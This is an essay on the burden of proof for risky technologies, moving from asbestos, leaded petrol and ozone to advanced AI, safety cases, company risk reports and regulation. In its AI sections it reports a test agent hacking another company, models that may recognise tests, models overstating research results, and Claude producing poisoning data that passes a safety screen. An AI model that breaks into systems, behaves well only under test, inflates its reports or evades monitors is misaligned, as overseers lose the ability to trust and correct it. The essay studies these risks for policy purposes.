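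Successful precautions are also hard to see. In the early 1970s the United States banned meat from sheep with scrapie, a brain disease, from human food and animal feed. The agency suggests that the ban may have helped the country avoid mad cow disease. But there is little to study when an epidemic doesn't happen, which makes precaution look less useful than it was.

The definition of a false alarm widens the disagreement. Under Hansen and colleagues' rules, closing German reactors wouldn't count as one, however many people died from coal smoke, because it removed a real, if small, risk of an accident. Most of the harms that critics complain about arose this way, when authorities correctly identified a risk but what replaced it was worse.

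Each side also chooses its cases by how they turned out. The agency's editors started with proven hazards, so they found dangers that had been missed. Economists who study nuclear closures chose a policy that had an obvious and polluting substitute. Optimists about technology also select by outcome when they cite solar panels.

Such collections provide little evidence about the right standard of proof, as an example shows. Suppose regulators receive 1,000 equally credible warnings. Restricting a harmless product does 1 unit of harm, and ignoring a real danger does 10. By the earlier formula, regulators should act if more than 1 in 11 warnings (about 9 per cent) are right.

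| Real dangers among 1,000 warnings | Cost of ignoring every warning | Cost of acting on every warning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 950 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 800 |

Acting on every warning would cost nearly twice as much as ignoring them all in the first row, but less than half as much in the second. Yet in either scenario, someone could list 14 tragic cases of neglected warnings and 14 foolish bans.

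To find out which row is closer to the truth, researchers would have to start with warnings rather than outcomes. For example, they could list every substance that scientists raised concerns about in 1980 and follow each one to the present, recording what regulators did and what people used instead. Hansen and colleagues came closer to this than the other studies described here, but they started with complaints about regulation, so they couldn't include restrictions that nobody had complained about.

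Until someone does that work, the record supports Steel's counterweight most strongly where a good substitute exists. The false alarms over saccharin and food irradiation did little harm because people could use other sweeteners and improve hygiene. Leaded petrol had an alternative from the start, so restricting it in the 1920s would have done little harm even if the lead had proved harmless. The German closures did a lot of harm because the substitute was coal. A transformative technology may have no close substitute, so the limited harm from past false alarms is weak evidence that restricting it would also do little harm.

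### Disasters with no survivors

Asbestos workers used to point out that some of their retired colleagues were healthy and came to the company's annual party for pensioners. Gee and Greenberg call this the "pensioners' party fallacy" because it leaves out the workers who had died. Deane had already noticed in 1898 that every unhealthy trade has a few long-serving workers who seem to thrive on it. The remedy was to collect figures on everyone who had worked in the factory, including those who had died.

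That remedy isn't available for a disaster that kills everyone. Suppose a technology that could cause one has existed for 80 years without an accident. An ordinary safety record of that length would rule out a yearly risk above about 3.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, which is already a weak assurance. This record also has the same gap as the collider argument that relied on the Earth's survival. Nobody would have been left to record a failure, so any survivors would see 80 years without an accident, whether the technology was safe or they had been lucky.

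After every harm in *Late lessons*, there were still people who could count the victims and change the rules. We therefore can't use the frequency of those harms to estimate how likely we are to suffer one that leaves nobody able to do so. Nor can we use the opposing evidence, from studies of power stations and rice, to estimate how much people would lose by forgoing a technology that would transform medicine.

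Past cases are a better guide to how companies and officials behave. General Motors said leaded petrol was safe without data to support the claim, and directors of an asbestos company tried to suppress a study that found ten times the expected rate of lung cancer. Developers with money at stake may also understate the much larger danger of a catastrophe.

The hole in the ozone layer is the closest of these cases to a global disaster. Scientists warned about chlorofluorocarbons in 1974, and governments agreed to limit them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, after Farman and his colleagues had found the hole. *A pro-active stratospheric ozone protection scenario* models a phase-out starting ten years before the protocol, which would have kept chlorine in the upper atmosphere below the level at which the hole was discovered, at a moderate extra cost. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric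 Ozone*, thought the world had escaped "by good fortune rather than good judgement". Nobody had planned for the damage to become measurable while there was still time to reverse it.

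## Who must show that advanced AI can be controlled

Governments have to choose a default for advanced AI before anyone has a useful record of its dangers. They could let companies keep building more capable systems unless someone shows a serious danger, or make companies stop at a certain level of capability until someone shows that going further is safe.

### Stopping until it is safe

The best-known demand for a stop is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry,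 Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the signatories. He says the proposal isn't a ban in the usual sense, only a request for adequate safety measures from developers who themselves see a significant chance that their technology will cause human extinction. That is a good reason to put the burden of proof on them, since developers who warn of this risk have little basis for objecting when asked for evidence that their technology won't cause extinction.

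Yoshua Bengio, another signatory, wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". No existing technology meets that standard, and a government that took it literally would ban superintelligence permanently. Russell's "adequate" could mean a risk of one in a hundred or one in a million. The statement gives no figure and doesn't specify who would decide when a consensus is broad enough.

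The institute also released a poll of Americans, in which 64 per cent agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded from the second figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But people who want ordinary safety rules for AI would also oppose unregulated development, so the 64 per cent is a better measure of support for a stop.

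A prohibition must specify what companies may not develop. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while Bloomberg described it as AI "vastly more capable than humans". AI already outperforms people in one field after another, so it could meet the institute's definition well before Bloomberg's. A ban on development also has to apply before the system exists, so officials would have to rely on a proxy, such as the computing power a company uses in training.

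Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that even controllable AI would be dangerous, because general intelligence may endanger any species that has it. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it, whereas humans have existed for about 300,000 years and already threaten their own survival. But nearly all species without general intelligence have died out, so a few survivors like the crabs are weak evidence that intelligence is dangerous.

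### Continuing until danger appears

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend the opposite default in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and about as slowly. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and hospitals and banks are slow to trust new software when mistakes could do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people to notice most problems while they are still small.

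Narayanan and Kapoor also think that making the model safe is often the wrong defence. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used to sell shoes or steal passwords, so it may be better to improve email filters. They warn that limits on who may build AI could make society more fragile, because people would depend on a few companies and one failure could affect everyone.

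This argument is good for harms that spread through customers, but weaker for AI that acts inside the company that built it, where adoption is fastest. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was still testing surprised the company by hacking another AI company, Hugging Face. A defender of the first default could answer that trial and error worked as it should, because OpenAI then slowed its development and began to overhaul its research and training systems.

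Much therefore depends on whether a warning comes in time. Suppose the benefit of more capable AI is 1, a catastrophe would cost 99, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI is unsafe enough to cause one. If a smaller accident always came first, companies could continue and stop when it happened. If it did not always come first, continuing would be worthwhile only if the chance of a timely warning were above about 91 per cent. The Hugging Face incident suggests that warnings do occur, but a system that hid its aims until it could act on them would give no warning.

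*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that European regulators designed their precautionary rules for an older kind of AI, and recommends separate rules for specific applications. The objection has some force, because the same language model can write poems and malware, so officials can't easily put it in a single risk class. But rules for medical or financial chatbots wouldn't have covered the agent that broke into Hugging Face, because it had no application yet.

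### How a safety case works

Developers who must show that a system is safe need a way to set out their evidence. Engineers in several industries use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

The developer first describes how people will use the system and which outcomes would be unacceptable. It then lists the ways in which those outcomes could come about, explains why each is unlikely, and gives evidence for each explanation. Somebody else looks for a danger missing from the list or an explanation that doesn't hold. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument that an AI developer could use:

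| Argument | What the developer must show |
|---|---|
| Inability | The system can't cause a catastrophe |
| Control | It might be able to, but safeguards would stop it |
| Trustworthiness | It could get past the safeguards, but it won't try to cause harm |
| Deference | A trustworthy AI adviser judges the system to be safe |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is structured like a safety case. Its section on misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) contains eight main claims. Two of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment has gone unnoticed, Anthropic thinks safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

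Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Suppose a reader starts with a 20 per cent estimate that such misalignment exists, and each kind of evidence is three times as likely to appear if the misalignment is absent as if it is present. If the four kinds are independent, the estimate falls to about 0.3 per cent.

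They may not be independent. Among the limitations, Anthropic lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes, and a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test could spoil several kinds of evidence at once. If there is a 10 per cent chance that all four are worthless for this reason, the estimate becomes

0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.3%,

more than seven times as high. More tests of the same kind would barely reduce it. Anthropic would need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour under test, such as a reliable way to examine its internal workings.

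### What makes a company stop

Two developers accepted part of the burden of proof in 2025. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic announced extra security for its model Claude Opus 4 and filters against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model could give dangerous help, though it hadn't established this. OpenAI gave a similar reason two months later for the biological safeguards on its ChatGPT agent.

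Both companies acted on a serious threat before anyone had proved it. The precautions were fairly mild, though, because filters and better security let a company keep developing and selling its models. Filters can also fail unnoticed. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters and raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

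The companies have been less willing to promise a halt. In its first policy on catastrophic risks, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if safety measures fell behind. *Time* magazine reported that the company dropped this promise in February 2026. Anthropic said instead that it would delay development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic (2026) calls its policy, whose latest version took effect in July, a voluntary framework.

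OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, requires the company to stop developing a model that reaches a "critical" level of capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. For AI that improves itself, one sign of that level would be AI making a generation of progress about every four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. However, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

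On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks for its next model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). He might extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*), but outsiders have no way to check that condition.

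News reports also disagree about what Anthropic delayed. Nolan writes that the company pushed back the model's training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, writes that it paused the general release of new models. This matters because a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Amodei has proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model for that work, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans a fuller policy on the pace of research.

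Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that doing so safely was impossible. Under this policy, development continues by default, and the standard of proof for stopping it is very high. Critics would have to convince the company that nobody can make AI safe, which is much harder than showing that nobody has yet done so.

### When the conclusion is right but the evidence is not enough

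In May 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people at the company used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

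METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic was therefore probably right about the risk but had not met its burden of proof. This failure has no consequences if companies may continue until somebody shows a danger. But if companies must stop until they show that their models are safe, Anthropic would have had to halt work on a model that was probably harmless, at least until it added the missing evidence.

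Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), writing for METR in October, reached a similar judgement in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

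In the terms of a safety case, the argument from inability was fairly convincing, but those from control and trustworthiness were not. This is a problem because inability doesn't last. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a model could cause a catastrophe, a 10 per cent chance that it would try, and a 50 per cent chance that it would get past the safeguards. The overall risk is

0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1%.

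If a later model is 90 per cent likely to be capable of causing a catastrophe and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 4.5 per cent. Better alignment and safeguards would have to cut that risk by a factor of 45 to return it to its earlier level of 0.1 per cent.

Anthropic's own risk ratings have risen. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misaligned models as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company rated it "low". On automated research, METR agreed that November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the July models posed a low risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research since its previous report.

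Outside reviewers still depend on the company's permission. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, although Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic did remove material from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement. A regulator bound by confidentiality could read the whole file, though the public would then have to trust the regulator.

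Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk about auditing and verification, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape control. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more detailed evidence. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, scientists with less to gain from speed could help set standards, and everyone could judge how good the evaluators are. If she is right, a law requiring "proof of safety" would achieve little until someone decides what counts as proof.

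### Asking AI to make AI safe

Some people hope that AI will do the missing safety research. Like plans that rely on carbon removal, this depends on a future technical fix. Companies build more dangerous systems now and expect a later invention to control them. AI would have to find methods that work on systems more capable than any yet tested, and find them before developers build those systems. People would also have to be able to tell that the methods work.

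There could be little time to show that advanced AI can be controlled. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) found that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of roughly tenfold a year.

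So far AI is much better at parts of research projects than at whole ones. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. But in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed. One achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and the other 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, though they had already been exposed to the method.

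In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. None of these studies measures whether AI can discover how to control a more capable AI. At the current pace of progress, the failures may soon be out of date, but the exaggerated results are a more serious worry in safety research, where an error could go unnoticed until the method was needed.

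Checking the work could also prevent safety research from keeping up. Suppose AI does the research ten times as fast as people, but people still have to check it. In work that makes AI more capable, automatic scores do most of the checking, so it takes only 2 per cent of the time the project used to take. In safety research, where the tests are less reliable, it takes 20 per cent. The overall gains in speed would be:

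| | AI works 10 times as fast | AI works 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Research on capabilities | 8.3 times | 33 times |
| Research on safety | 3.3 times | 4.8 times |

The percentages are invented, but with any such difference, faster AI widens the gap between capabilities and safety research. Developers could reduce the gap by giving safety research more computing power or finding quicker ways to check it. They could also let AI do the checking, which saves time but means trusting another AI system.

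Suppose AI proposes 100 safety methods, of which 20 work. If 19 of the working methods and 16 of the other 80 pass the tests, about 54 per cent of the methods that pass will work. If the AI learns what passes the tests, so that half of the bad methods get through, the figure falls to 32 per cent. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude to write training data that would make a small model misaligned but still pass a safety screen, and Claude succeeded when given enough attempts.

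Anthropic's August report includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment. This review may catch mistakes, as a human colleague's would. But the assessment concerns whether models like Claude are misaligned, and a misaligned model might approve it too. A safety argument that defers to an AI adviser needs independent evidence that the adviser is trustworthy, so it can't be the first argument for trusting an AI.

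### AI safety research and carbon removal

Carbon removal and automated safety research differ in ways that affect how much proof to require:

| | Carbon removal | Automated safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Damage so far | Scientists have measured the warming and know its cause | There have been break-ins and other incidents, but no catastrophe |
| Cost of finding out a year late | About 0.018°C of extra warming at 40 billion tonnes a year | Unknown, but a year may bring much more capable AI |
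| If the repair fails | Warming lasts for centuries and some damage is permanent | People might lose control suddenly and permanently |
| Benefit of continuing | Energy, which solar power can increasingly supply | Possible cures and other gains with no close substitute |
| How to check the repair | Measure the carbon that stays in storage | No agreed test |

Restrictions on carbon dioxide emissions are easier to justify than restrictions on AI because the damage from warming has been measured, not just forecast. AI could also bring larger benefits, and Bostrom calculates how much people alive now might lose from a long delay. Both points favour a less demanding standard for continuing with AI.

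Speed and reversibility favour a stricter standard of proof for AI safety research than for carbon removal. A planner who learns that carbon removal is failing can cut emissions faster the next year. The mistake will have added a limited amount of warming, although even that could matter if an ice sheet is close to collapse. A developer who learns that safety research has failed may have no time to respond. Inspectors can also measure how much carbon has been removed, so governments can count on more removal as the evidence improves, whereas nobody can yet measure safety research in that way.

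AI developers can argue that more capable AI might be better at safety research, and that researchers may need to study advanced systems to learn how to control them. Oil companies have no similar argument, because burning fossil fuels doesn't make carbon removal work better. This argument could justify building a more capable model, but the developer should then have to show what researchers would learn from it that they can't learn from existing models, and that the company would use it for safety before using it to build a still more capable successor.

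Companies can also do more safety research without a better model. Nolan reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees from its model-building teams to safety and security work. By the standards that apply to carbon removal, there is already enough evidence to fund this kind of research, but not enough to count on a particular level of safety by a particular date or to put off other precautions.

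### What the law requires now

The European Union's AI Act puts part of the burden on developers. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they don't need a regulator's approval before release. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), says the European Commission gained powers on 2 August 2026 to enforce these duties. It can demand information and impose fines. About three weeks later, it asked several developers, reportedly including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, how they were complying.

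The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, says the Act is enough to deal with autonomous AI agents, but Jahangir reports that scientific advisers want stronger oversight of models that companies develop for their own use. The Commission has withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability. According to AEI, the directive would have held operators of lower-risk systems at fault for unexpected harm unless they proved they had taken proper care.

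California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own plan. But the law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so a company can comply without showing that its models are safe.

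The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading developers signed in September 2026, adds voluntary promises. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies' deadline for hiring auditors. Amodei wants legislation to make risk assessments and audits compulsory. According to Nolan, the assessments would cover training runs inside companies.

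In November 2026 several non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop five companies from developing more advanced AI. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reports that the non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings of a threat to humanity. Plaintiffs ordinarily have to prove their case, and development can continue unless the court orders a halt. The warnings may help the plaintiffs show that the danger is credible, but the plaintiffs must also persuade the court that building the technology breaks the law.
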